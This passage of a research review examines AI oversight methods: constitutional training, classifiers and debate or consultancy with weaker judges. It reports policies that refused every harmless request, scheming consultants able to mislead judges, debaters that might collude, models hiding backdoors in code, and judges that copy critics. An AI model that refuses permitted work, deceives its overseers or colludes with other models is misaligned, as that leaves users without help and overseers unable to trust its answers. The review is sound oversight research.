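They then trained a medium-sized policy with each grader. Its safety stayed roughly constant, even with a grader that was wrong more often than right, but larger graders made it more willing to answer harmless requests. Weak graders mostly taught the policy to refuse, which also prevents harmful answers. An early run with human labels had the same problem. The policy refused every harmless request in the test and got a perfect safety score. Measuring only harmful answers would therefore wrongly suggest that the grader's size made no difference.

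In the main experiment, the policy and the grader were both large, so the grader had no size advantage. Human evaluators found 97.3% of the policy's answers free of disallowed content, up from 93.6% for a helpful-only policy. It answered 97.0% of harmless requests, slightly below the helpful-only policy's 98.1%. With training on human safety labels, 100% of answers were free of disallowed content, but the policy answered only 84.7% of harmless requests.

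Mu and colleagues also ran a comparison similar to the one that had weakened the case for feedback training in the study by Sharma and colleagues. They trained a medium-sized policy without the rule-based reward, using the strong model and the rules only to produce example answers for SFT. Safety improved moderately but less than with the full method, so in this case the reward added something that imitation did not. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the rules, though, because the researchers had also used them to select the example answers.

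### How capable must a model be to criticise itself?

A model that supervises itself has to recognise its own harmful answers. *Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated the Anthropic procedure with Llama 3 8B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest model. The model first learned to follow instructions by training on answers written by GPT-4. It then critiqued and revised its own answers, and trained on about 10,000 of the revisions. Finally, it was trained with DPO on 5,000 pairs of its answers.

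The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative drop of 40.8%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score dropped by one point.

The final model also showed signs of model collapse, the degeneration that can follow when a model trains on generated text. At the end of some answers, it kept wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to revisions that contained strings of repeated emojis, which the model had learned to imitate as repeated sentences. Zhang suggests that self-improvement emerges only in larger models, but results from a single model can't establish that. Filtering out the faulty revisions might have solved the problem without a larger model.

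GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in each DPO pair, so this wasn't pure self-supervision either. The published scores cover only the start and end of the process, so they don't separate the effect of the model's own revisions from that of GPT-4o's labels. The labels also combine GPT-4o's judgement with the principles in its prompt.

In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, Chacón Menke and Tan (2025) had each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters critique and revise its own answers to 90 harmful prompts, without help from outside models or further training. They had first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse through abliteration, which removes a single direction from a model's internal activations.

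Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model built on the same base improved the most. The DeepSeek model produced no harmful revisions in several of the six categories. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B improved little, usually because their critiques missed the harm. Some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer.

General ability doesn't explain the ranking. After abliteration, the DeepSeek model scored lowest on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 55.7%, compared with 68.1% for Llama, 70.6% for Qwen and 71.2% for Gemma. Yet it was the most successful at correcting itself, perhaps because it reasons at length before answering.

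Abliteration may have caused much of the difference. It barely affected the two Llama-based models, but Qwen's score on a test of everyday moral judgement fell from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to chance. Qwen almost always answered no when asked whether an action was wrong, though it could still identify harmful situations in a multiple-choice test.

That contrast matters for constitutional training because the model answers an open question in the critique stage but chooses between two options in the labelling stage. A small model might therefore be usable as a feedback model before it can write useful critiques of its own responses.

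Neither study identifies a minimum model size. Chacón Menke and Tan did not include a condition without a critique, and their revision prompt already told the model to refuse harmful requests, so some of the improvement may have come from that instruction alone. That condition would be especially informative here because the original ablation found that critiques made the most difference in small models.

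### A new criterion for the same judge

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) studies character training, a newer form of constitutional training in which a model learns a consistent set of traits from documents about its constitution, example answers and reinforcement learning. The model being trained was gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. Several Claude models wrote the documents and questions and judged the answers, so this pipeline depends heavily on outside models.

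The researchers then rewarded the policy for breaking a rule by fully answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. On the other prompts, either a helpfulness judge or a constitution judge determined the reward. Both judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their instructions and scoring. The table gives the share of new harmful requests, also disguised as mathematics, that received a seriously harmful answer. Ranges cover different models and starting points.

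| Policy and judge | After 60 steps | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, helpfulness judge | 82% | 92% |
| Original model, constitution judge | 67% | not run |
| Character-trained, helpfulness judge | 51–71% | 85–91% |
| Character-trained, constitution judge | 16–32% | 57–73% |

The constitution judge slowed the spread of harmful answers but didn't prevent it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was again the evaluator, but the comparisons came out the same when the researchers checked a sample with a DeepSeek model.

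The swap shows that a judge's criterion can matter a great deal when the judge model is fixed. It doesn't show that a constitution is better than a short safety instruction, because the constitution judge was compared with a helpfulness judge explicitly instructed to ignore whether a request was harmful. The helpfulness judge also gave graded scores, while the constitution judge gave only 1 or 0.

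A smaller experiment in the same study tested the effect of the written text more directly. Khursheed and colleagues deleted the rule against harm from one constitution, removed the matching criteria from the judges, and repeated the character training. Before any training, gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8.1% of the disguised requests. Character training reduced this to 0.3% both with and without the harm rule. The two versions also became harmful at about the same rate when the researchers rewarded harmful answers. The reduction in harm must have come from something else in the training, such as the other rules or the example answers.

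The text clearly did matter for rules the model would not have followed without it. Every constitution included a rule to prefer six cheeses common in America, including Colby and Monterey Jack, to six European ones. The original model rarely chose the American cheeses, but the character-trained models almost always did.

The two results are consistent if written principles have the most effect when they describe unusual behavior. A model that already avoids harm has little to learn from a rule against it, but a model is unlikely to dislike Stilton without being instructed to. The evidence is limited to one policy, which the researchers trained once on each constitution.

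### Classifiers built from a constitution

A constitution can also guide the training of a separate classifier that blocks dangerous requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic researchers used a constitution to define harmful and permitted content and to generate synthetic training examples. One classifier checked what users wrote, and another checked the model's output as the model generated it.

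The classifier learns the principles from its training examples, so detection can change even if the constitution stays the same. A larger classifier may learn finer distinctions from the same examples, and a better generator may write more realistic attacks. To separate the effects of size and data, researchers would train classifiers of different sizes on the same examples, then train a classifier of one size on different sets of examples.

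The successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), shows how much can change without a new constitution. Its classifiers judge an output in the context of the conversation, which helps them catch disguised content, and the system runs its most compute-intensive classifier only on material that a lighter one has flagged. The researchers suggest future improvements through training on data from automated attacks and data that looks more like real traffic. Such a system could catch more attacks than its predecessor without having better principles.

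### The missing comparison

None of these experiments isolates how much the principles contribute to safety training. To do that, researchers would have one strong model label the same pairs of answers three times: once with the full constitution, once with a one-line instruction to choose the less harmful answer, and once with no guidance beyond the question of which answer is better. They would then train a copy of the same policy on each set of labels. In the notation used earlier, the policy trained on the labels made without guidance gives S(0, strong), and the one trained on the labels made with the constitution gives S(1, strong).

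The middle condition is needed because the constitution both instructs the labeller to consider harm and explains in detail what counts as harm. If the one-line instruction worked as well as the constitution, the detailed explanation would not matter.

Lee and colleagues ran part of this experiment. They gave their largest labeller either a basic question about which response was better or detailed instructions like those given to human raters. The table shows the labeller's agreement with human preferences.

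| Instructions | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |

Changing the length of the instructions made a difference of at most 1.3 points, whereas moving from the smallest labeller to the largest had added 15.3 points on summaries. This suggests that the labeller's ability matters far more than the length of its instructions, at least when the goal is to predict ordinary human preferences. However, the researchers didn't train separate policies to compare the two kinds of instruction, and instructions for raters differ somewhat from a constitution.

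*Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024) came closer to the full comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a doctor, a patient and a critic that advised the doctor after a first conversation. The critic received either detailed guidelines on communicating with patients, a shorter text about empathy, a brief statement that it was advising a doctor, or no constitution. The doctor then spoke to the patient again, and 215 people compared the resulting conversations.

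The detailed guidelines did best on building a relationship, involving the patient in decisions and responding to emotions. They made no clear difference to gathering or providing information, and they did worse than no constitution on helping patients understand how to look after their health. The brief statement was indistinguishable from no constitution on all six measures.

Because the critic was the same model throughout, the gains on the three emotional measures come from the text. But the guidelines closely matched the questions that the raters answered, which gave them an advantage. There were only two conversations for each constitution, so one unusually good or bad conversation could have swayed the results. Redgate and colleagues did no training, and assumed that improvements from a critic's advice would carry over to a model trained on the improved conversations.

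Even a careful version of the missing experiment couldn't remove the labeller's existing knowledge of good answers. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), which infers principles that might explain preference data, used two prompts to deal with this problem. One lets the model use its general knowledge of human preferences where the principles don't cover a case. The other discourages this, so that small differences between constitutions show up more clearly. The first is closer to how developers would use a constitution, while the second is better for measuring the effect of the text. A study that used only the second would exaggerate how much the wording matters in practice.

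Comparing the labels would be an easy first step. Suppose the constitution changes the preferred answer in 4,000 of 100,000 pairs. The policies would then train on the same choices in 96% of pairs, and a large difference between them would be surprising unless the other 4,000 were unusually important. Reading those 4,000 pairs would also show what the extra text had changed.

If the labels did differ, the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with a weaker labeller, since detailed principles might help a model that understands harm less well. They would also need to count refusals of harmless requests, because the OpenAI results show that counting only harmful answers can hide large differences between graders. They should also include a few rules that the labeller would not apply unprompted. Without such rules, a constitution that repeats what the labeller already does could look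 useless, even though the same method would work well for a developer with unusual rules.

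## Early debate experiments: hidden information, stronger debaters and stronger judges

Debate, like constitutional training, depends on capable models, so the judge may become more accurate because of what the debaters know. Many experiments in 2024 and 2025 added another possible cause by giving the debaters a text that the judge could not read.

The hidden text explains much of the best-known gains. Stronger judges did better fairly consistently, while stronger debaters helped mainly when they had a text to quote. The debate format helped most clearly on questions that the strong model got wrong.

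### A story that only the debaters can read

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Everyone answered these questions correctly with unlimited time, but most people got them wrong after 45 seconds with the story. The choices for each question were narrowed to the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. A judge who had not read the story then picked an answer.

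The debaters could quote the story. A simple program checked each quote and marked exact matches as verified. The researchers told the judge to trust only verified quotes. For the consultancy baseline, they ran one session for each answer and gave the consultant twice as many words per turn as a debater, so the judge read about as much as in a debate.

The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without retraining them. In the main comparison, the debater wrote 16 versions of each argument. GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, estimated how likely a judge would be to side with each version, and the debater used the one with the highest estimate. Another technique, in which a second model criticised a draft and the debater rewrote it, worked less well. Neither technique used the correct answers.

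| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The 89% comes from earlier research on a wider set of hard questions, and people would probably score higher on the ones used here. Guessing would give 50%, so the unaided model knew nothing useful about the stories. One way to measure the effect of debate is as a share of the benefit of reading the story:

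share recovered = (debate − unaided) / (with story − unaided)

For the model judge, this is (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or about 0.6.

Most of that benefit seems to come from the quotes. When the debaters could use only arguments, the judge's accuracy fell because they could lie about the story more easily. When they could use only quotes, accuracy was higher than with quotes and arguments together, so in this setting the arguments helped the side with the wrong answer.

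The format still mattered, because the judge did much worse with consultants, who could also use verified quotes. Of the consultancies that people misjudged, 74% went wrong because the judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to quote that evidence. People misjudged debates most often because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotes.

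The back-and-forth of debate mattered less. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and people who could question the debaters were no more accurate than people who just read the transcript.

### When nothing is hidden

Hiding a story from the judge creates an information gap, which would close if the judge could read the same text as the debaters. In a capability gap, everyone sees the same question, but the debaters are better at answering it. Supervisors of very advanced AI will probably face both. Quotes help less with a capability gap, because there may be no document that shows why a difficult piece of reasoning is correct.

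Khan and colleagues had tried debate without hidden text and found no benefit. Arguments between GPT-4 debaters did not raise the score of a weaker judge, Claude 2, on a broad test of knowledge. When GPT-4 was both debater and judge, debate did worse than a single model on nine of ten benchmarks. The researchers suspected that the weaker judge couldn't weigh the arguments well enough. A judge that already knows something about the question can also ignore the debate, which is hard to do when the answer is in a story it hasn't read.

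Another obstacle was that debaters often conceded. Models trained to be honest tend to do so when told to defend a false answer, although a long story usually contains enough ambiguous passages to keep them arguing. Concessions raise the judge's score by revealing which answer is false, but they don't show that debate works, because a model that was mistaken or willing to lie would not concede.

Kenton and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of the two gaps, using nine question sets. In three, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see. Five hid nothing from the judge and covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. The ninth combined text with images. The science questions came in two versions, and in one the debaters had an expert's explanation of the answer.

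The debaters were all Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were four models of different strengths. The table compares how each judge did after a debate with how it did when answering directly, without help or access to the article.

| Judge | Hidden article | Text only, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No clear difference |
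| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

The right-hand column contains only one improvement, and its p-value of 0.037 is not very convincing given so many comparisons. The last row of that column is weak evidence about oversight, since the judge there was as capable as the debaters. Debate again made no clear difference on the questions with images, where only Gemini Pro 1.5 could act as judge.

When the task included an article, every judge did best by reading it directly. Even a weak model did better reading the article than judging a debate about it between two stronger models.

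The researchers remained fairly optimistic. Developers train and select models partly for their ability to answer questions directly, and judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task that models would do better with a little training. People may also be better judges. Carro and colleagues later found a 16-point gain with human judges in debates without hidden text, but their model judges showed no comparable gain in most conditions.

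### Consultants who must argue for the wrong answer

Debate beat consultancy on every task Kenton and colleagues tried, including those where no information was hidden from the judge. But consultants were assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed every consultant would score only 50%, however much the consultant knew.

Let c be the chance that the judge accepts a consultant's correct answer, and w the chance that the judge accepts a wrong one. With assigned positions:

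accuracy = ½c + ½(1 − w)

If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right a share q of the time, this becomes:

accuracy = qc + (1 − q)(1 − w)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 70% of wrong ones. If the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge is right 60% of the time. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend and is right 84% of the time, the judge is right about 80% of the time. A debate that brought the judge to 70% would therefore look helpful compared with the 60% baseline but harmful compared with the 80% one.

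Experimenters assigned positions to imitate a bad case in which human feedback doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so training gives the model no incentive to prefer the truth. Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that it's usually better to let the model choose its side, even if it may be scheming (secretly working against its overseers). Developers would train the model to be as convincing as possible, then use its choice as the final answer. If the truth is easier to argue for, a model trained this way does best by choosing the truth, whatever its other goals.

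Open consultancy also lets the model work through a long calculation before choosing which answer to defend. If the result is hard to predict, a debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation in front of the judge, because half the time it would help the opponent.

Akbir Khan, who had led the hidden-story study, objected that the truth may have no advantage when the judge hears only one side. A model can write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either one alone, but would have a better chance of spotting the false one after seeing both. If the false argument is more convincing, a scheming consultant that chooses its own side can mislead the judge every time, whereas one that is assigned a side has to argue for the truth half the time.

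Kenton and colleagues tested a version of open consultancy by keeping only the sessions in which the consultant was assigned the answer it gave when asked directly. The judge still gave the verdict. For comparison, they marked the debater whose side matched the model's own answer as the protagonist in each debate. Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

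With this fairer baseline, debate lost its overall advantage. On the hidden-article tasks, judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either, and the weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

But when the strong model had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often in a debate, though they also rejected more of its correct answers. For example, if a model answers 84 of 100 questions correctly, a judge who accepts all its answers is also right on 84. If debate leads the judge to reject half of the 16 wrong answers and a tenth of the 84 right ones, the judge corrects 8 errors and introduces about 8 new ones. Accuracy hardly changes, but the judge accepts only half as many of the model's errors. That could be valuable in training, because a judge who accepts a model's errors rewards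 them.

The first published version of these results understated the accuracy of weak judges in open consultancy. Roger pointed out that these judges scored lower than they would have by trusting the consultant. Kenton and colleagues then found that their code had chosen the consultant's side using the weak judge's answers instead of the consultant's own. After the correction, the weak judges were roughly as accurate as the strong model answering directly.

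Assigning positions may also distort debates. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater assigned the true answer may not believe it. If models argue better for what they believe, some of the truth's apparent advantage in these experiments comes from debaters being right about most questions. The same tendency would help the wrong side whenever the model was mistaken.

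### Do stronger debaters help the judge?

Khan and colleagues tested how the debaters' skill affects the verdict by holding a tournament among 20 debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of optimisation. They gave each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. Debaters had higher ratings when arguing for correct answers than for wrong ones, and the difference was larger for more persuasive debaters.

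The researchers then had copies of the same model debate each other. More persuasive models led to more accurate verdicts. The opposite happened with consultants, because optimisation improved their arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones.

This looks like evidence that capable debaters themselves help the judge. But the stronger debaters also used more and longer verified quotes, so part of the effect may again be access to the story. Kenton and colleagues' results fit that explanation. With hidden articles, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in the earlier study. With nothing hidden, both the debaters' ratings and the judge's accuracy varied much less. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments seemed to raise Gemini Pro 1.5's rating but didn't noticeably improve the judge's accuracy.

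A follow-up experiment, supported by the research training programmes MATS and SPAR, had the same result with school mathematics. The researchers generated wrong answers with worked solutions for 100 problems, then ran one-turn debates with four judges and seven debaters, ranging from Llama 2 7B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently beat a judge working alone.

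The persuasiveness ratings also depended on which model was judging. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 7B judge with the larger Llama 2 model. A high rating may therefore partly reflect a style the judge shares, which would have little to do with the truth.

### Stronger judges and the scaling of oversight

Changing the judge affected accuracy more dependably. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to different models, GPT-4-Turbo was more accurate than Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5 at every level of debater skill. Taking the majority of several GPT-4-Turbo verdicts added another 4 points. With the same kind of debate, human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 76% for the model judge.

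*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. With debate, language models playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. Replacing the human judges with models therefore raised accuracy by 8.4 points, slightly more than debate did, possibly because the models already knew more about COVID-19.

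A weak judge can choose the wrong answer even when the debaters argue well. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about formal logic in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to the judge's faulty logic. The losing debater had often identified the flaw in the opponent's argument, but the judge didn't take this into account.

In their four oversight games, Engels and colleagues gave each model one Elo rating as the overseer and another as the overseen party. In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by picking the right answer:

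P(overseer wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^((E_overseen − E_overseer)/400)]

They then compared these ratings with general ability, g, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected each rating to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play the game at all, then to rise in a straight line, and to flatten again once extra ability stopped helping. Between the two flat parts, the rating is:

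E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

Here g₁ is the minimum ability needed, E₁ is the rating at that point, and α is the number of points gained in the game per point of general ability. If α is 0.5, a model with 100 more points of general ability is 50 points better at that role.

In debates on three of the four question sets, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' rating stayed flat. On the fourth, a set of yes-or-no questions about encyclopaedia articles, both were mostly flat. The researchers had expected the debaters' rating to stay flat because debate is adversarial. A more capable model argues better for the wrong answer, but its equally capable opponent also argues better for the right one.

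This is somewhat encouraging for debate. When the same models hid backdoors in code, the overseen side's rating rose steeply with ability and the overseer's rose much less. In debate, at least over this range of models, more capable debaters were no harder to judge. They were also no easier to judge, though we would expect them to be from the hidden-story experiment. If stronger debaters always led to more accurate verdicts, their rating in this game would fall as they became more capable.

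The pattern doesn't show that the debate format helps the judge, though. Judges that ignored the debate and answered from their own knowledge would produce it too, because more capable judges would know more of the answers and the debaters' ability would make no difference. That could easily have happened on the questions about common misconceptions and formal logic, where nothing was hidden from the judge. It is less likely on the questions about science fiction stories, which the judge could not read.

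Each set also had only 20 questions. The estimated success rate of 51.7% for debate is barely better than tossing a coin, which would almost never win the other games. The researchers assumed that the two debaters would oppose each other, but advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Would it have been better to ask the debater?

These studies mostly compared debate with the judge's unaided score or with consultancy. Some of them also allow a comparison with the debater's own answer, S(0, strong) in the earlier notation. In the hidden-story experiment, a model that could read the story scored 92.5%. A debater asked directly would probably have scored about the same, well above the model judge's 76% and somewhat above the 88% that people reached.

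On Kenton and colleagues' text questions with no hidden information, Gemini Pro 1.5 scored 84% when it answered directly. It scored lower when it judged debates between copies of itself, and the other judges were generally weaker. Someone who only wanted the right answers would have done better to accept Gemini Pro 1.5's direct answers than to use debate.

As with OpenTrust, it is hard for debate to improve on simply asking the model while models usually tell the truth. None of these experiments included a debater that was deceptive when simply asked, so they can't show whether a weak judge would be more accurate than a deceptive debater.

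The original proposal also included training models on the judge's verdicts, which none of these main comparisons did. Choosing the most persuasive of 16 arguments is a rough substitute. With real training, debaters might become better at exposing each other's errors or at exploiting the judge's weaknesses.

Even with honest models, a judge could in principle beat the debater by accepting its good answers and catching its mistakes. This is most likely on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one and the judge can see everything needed to check it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses tasks closer to this kind, such as programming problems where the judge sees both the problem and a proposed answer.

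## Proposer–critic debate: does the judge check the critic or copy it?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests debate on programming problems and logic puzzles, without hiding anything from the judge. Debate helped the judge a great deal in three of five pairs of models and not at all in the other two. But where it helped, the judge was about as accurate as the critic alone, so the judge may mostly have repeated the critic's verdict.

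### One answer and one critic

In these debates, a proposer writes a solution, and a critic, a second copy of the same model, reads it and says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend an assigned answer. The two then exchange two rounds of speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the solution is correct. The instructions describe this as a collaborative review in which both sides win if the solution is right and the critic accepts it, and both lose if it is wrong and the critic misses the fault.

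The researchers compared four formats, using the same solutions wherever possible.

| Format | What the judge reads besides the problem |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | The solution |
| Consultancy | The solution and the proposer's speeches in its defence |
| Critic's opening | The solution and the critic's first assessment |
| Full debate | The solution, the critic's first assessment and both sides' speeches |

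The consultancy here is open consultancy, since the proposer defends its own solution.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The debaters solved between 60% and 74% of the problems when working alone. The judges solved 52% to 65% of the programming problems, but only 12.5% and 28.8% of the puzzles.

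### Scoring the judge

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge could score well on plain accuracy by accepting everything. The researchers used macro-F1 instead. It averages two F1 scores, one for spotting correct solutions and one for spotting wrong ones. For each kind of solution:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is 70% accurate. Its F1 for correct solutions is 140/170, or 0.82, but its F1 for wrong solutions is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A second judge accepts 60 of the 70 correct solutions and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones. It is 80% accurate, its two F1 scores are 0.86 and 0.67, and its macro-F1 is 0.76. Below, a point of macro-F1 means 0.01.

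### Three pairs gained and two did not

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal published the scores for every format in an update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (June 2026). The table's last column gives the score of the critic's own verdicts, calculated from the error counts in the original paper.

| Debater and judge | Task | Answer alone | Consultancy | Full debate | Critic's own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
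| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 0.856 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 0.898 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 0.741 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 0.731 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.735 |

Debate added 14.0 points over consultancy for both the larger Qwen pair and the Gemini pair, and 15.7 points for the Opus pair. The changes for the other two pairs, +1.4 and −0.2, were not statistically significant. The samples were large enough to rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points for those two pairs, but not smaller gains.

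The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. The larger Qwen judge accepted a wrong program in 16.0% of all cases with consultancy and 8.7% with debate. The Gemini and Opus judges improved by similar amounts, and none of the three rejected many more correct solutions. Correctly rejecting wrong solutions is especially valuable if the verdicts serve as rewards in training.

The two groups differ in the critic–judge gap, which is the critic's score minus the judge's score on the answer alone. The gap was 12 to 20 points in the three pairs that gained and less than 1 point in the smaller Qwen pair. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic scored about 6 points below the judge. A critic that classifies answers no better than the judge can't help the judge much.

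In every pair, models were better at checking answers than at writing them. Models that solved 60% to 74% of problems classified 76% to 91% of solutions correctly. This was true even in the pairs where debate had no effect, so it doesn't predict the split.

Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. The three that gained also contain the most capable models, so a large critic–judge gap might only reflect something else that capable models share.

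### Did the judges check anything?

The researchers propose a second condition, which is that the judge has to check the critic's assessment rather than just summarise it. They had Claude Opus read samples of the transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input. The table gives the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had done such work.

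| Judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The two judges that gained nothing did much less checking once a critic was present. Nobody compared Claude's ratings with a human reader's, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a drop from 67% to 16% is too large for rating errors to explain.

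In one programming problem, the judge checked the critic's objection by testing the program itself. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below n. With three nodes, it would try to build trees for totals of 3 and 4, although the minimum is 5. Without the critic, the Qwen judge traced the program on the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted it. After the critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge made up a test case that neither debater had used, traced the program on it and found the fault.

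The gpt-oss judge handled a similar case badly. The critic correctly warned that a program failed on input 0, where the right answer is 1. The judge claimed in a table that the program had a special rule for that input, but the program had no such rule and printed 4. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence.

High checking rates don't show that a judge reached its verdict independently, though. In 35% to 70% of the cases where judges accepted faulty programs, they had run only the test cases that the proposer or the critic supplied. Even when a judge works through an example correctly, the critic can still lead it to a verdict by choosing the example.

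The scores support the same conclusion. In all three pairs that gained, the judge scored within about 3 points of the critic. The Opus judge did best relative to its critic, making 23 errors on 119 puzzles compared with the critic's 26. The larger Qwen judge did slightly worse than its critic.

Elasky and colleagues looked at this more directly in the update by separating cases where the critic was right from cases where it was wrong. They measured the judge's recall, the share of cases of a given kind that it classified correctly.

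| Debater and judge | Recall when the critic was right | Recall when the critic was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

They concluded that debate's gains probably come from the critic's better classification and that "the judge's behavior is likely just rubber stamping", even though the prompt told judges to verify the solution themselves.

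That may be slightly too harsh. A judge that always copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second, but these judges got about half of the second group right. The critic also tends to make mistakes on hard problems, where a judge that never saw the critic would do worse too. Measuring copying would require the same judge's verdicts on the same solutions without the critic. If the judge's recall on the second group were already near 0.47 without the critic, the critic's errors would not have lowered it.

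The judge and critic in every pair also came from the same model family, so they may miss the same errors. A judge from another family might catch more of the critic's errors, or it might follow the critic's arguments less well.

### The strong critic as judge

If the judge mostly repeats the critic, the obvious alternative is to let the critic's model give the verdict. The researchers tried this in an appendix for the larger Qwen pair. They kept every solution and speech but replaced the judge with the 122-billion-parameter model that had played proposer and critic. They also tried a simpler judge prompt.

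| Judge and prompt | Answer alone | Consultancy | Critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B, original | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.746 | 0.774 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
| 122B, original | 0.801 | 0.805 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.788 | 0.820 | 0.846 | 0.839 |

With the original prompt, the critic's opening raised the weak judge's score from 0.661 to 0.846, a gain of 18.5 points. The strong model scored 0.801 on the answer alone, so using it as the judge would have gained 14.0 of those points without a critic, leaving 4.5 attributable to the method.

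Even that share depends on the prompt. The same strong model scored 0.856 when it gave its verdicts under the critic's instructions. Passing the verdict through a weak judge scored a point lower than that. A researcher who tries only one prompt for the auxiliary-alone baseline can therefore easily make a method look better than it is.

The weak judge's baseline also depended on its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to build its own check before deciding. The 35B judge sometimes responded by inventing faults, and in one case it rejected a correct program over a supposed bug that the preceding line explicitly prevented. Without these instructions, its scores on the answer alone and with consultancy rose by more than 8 points, while its scores with a critic hardly changed. Debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 7.3,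 and the researchers treat the lower figure as the sounder estimate.

However, a simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores in every format, partly because the judge more often gave verdicts in an unreadable form.

In the two columns with a critic, a much stronger judge is about as accurate as a weak one. We would expect this if both judges copied the critic's verdict. Another possible explanation is that both have reached a limit on accuracy because none of these models can assess the remaining problems.

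The bottom two rows are the best evidence that the method itself contributes something. In these rows the proposer, critic and judge are all the same model, so none is larger than the others. Adding the critic's opening raised the score by 4.6 points with the original prompt and 5.7 with the simpler one, both statistically significant. A second assessment with different instructions seems to help even when it comes from an equally strong model. Full debate beat consultancy by less, 3.3 and 1.9 points, and the 1.9-point difference could be due to chance.

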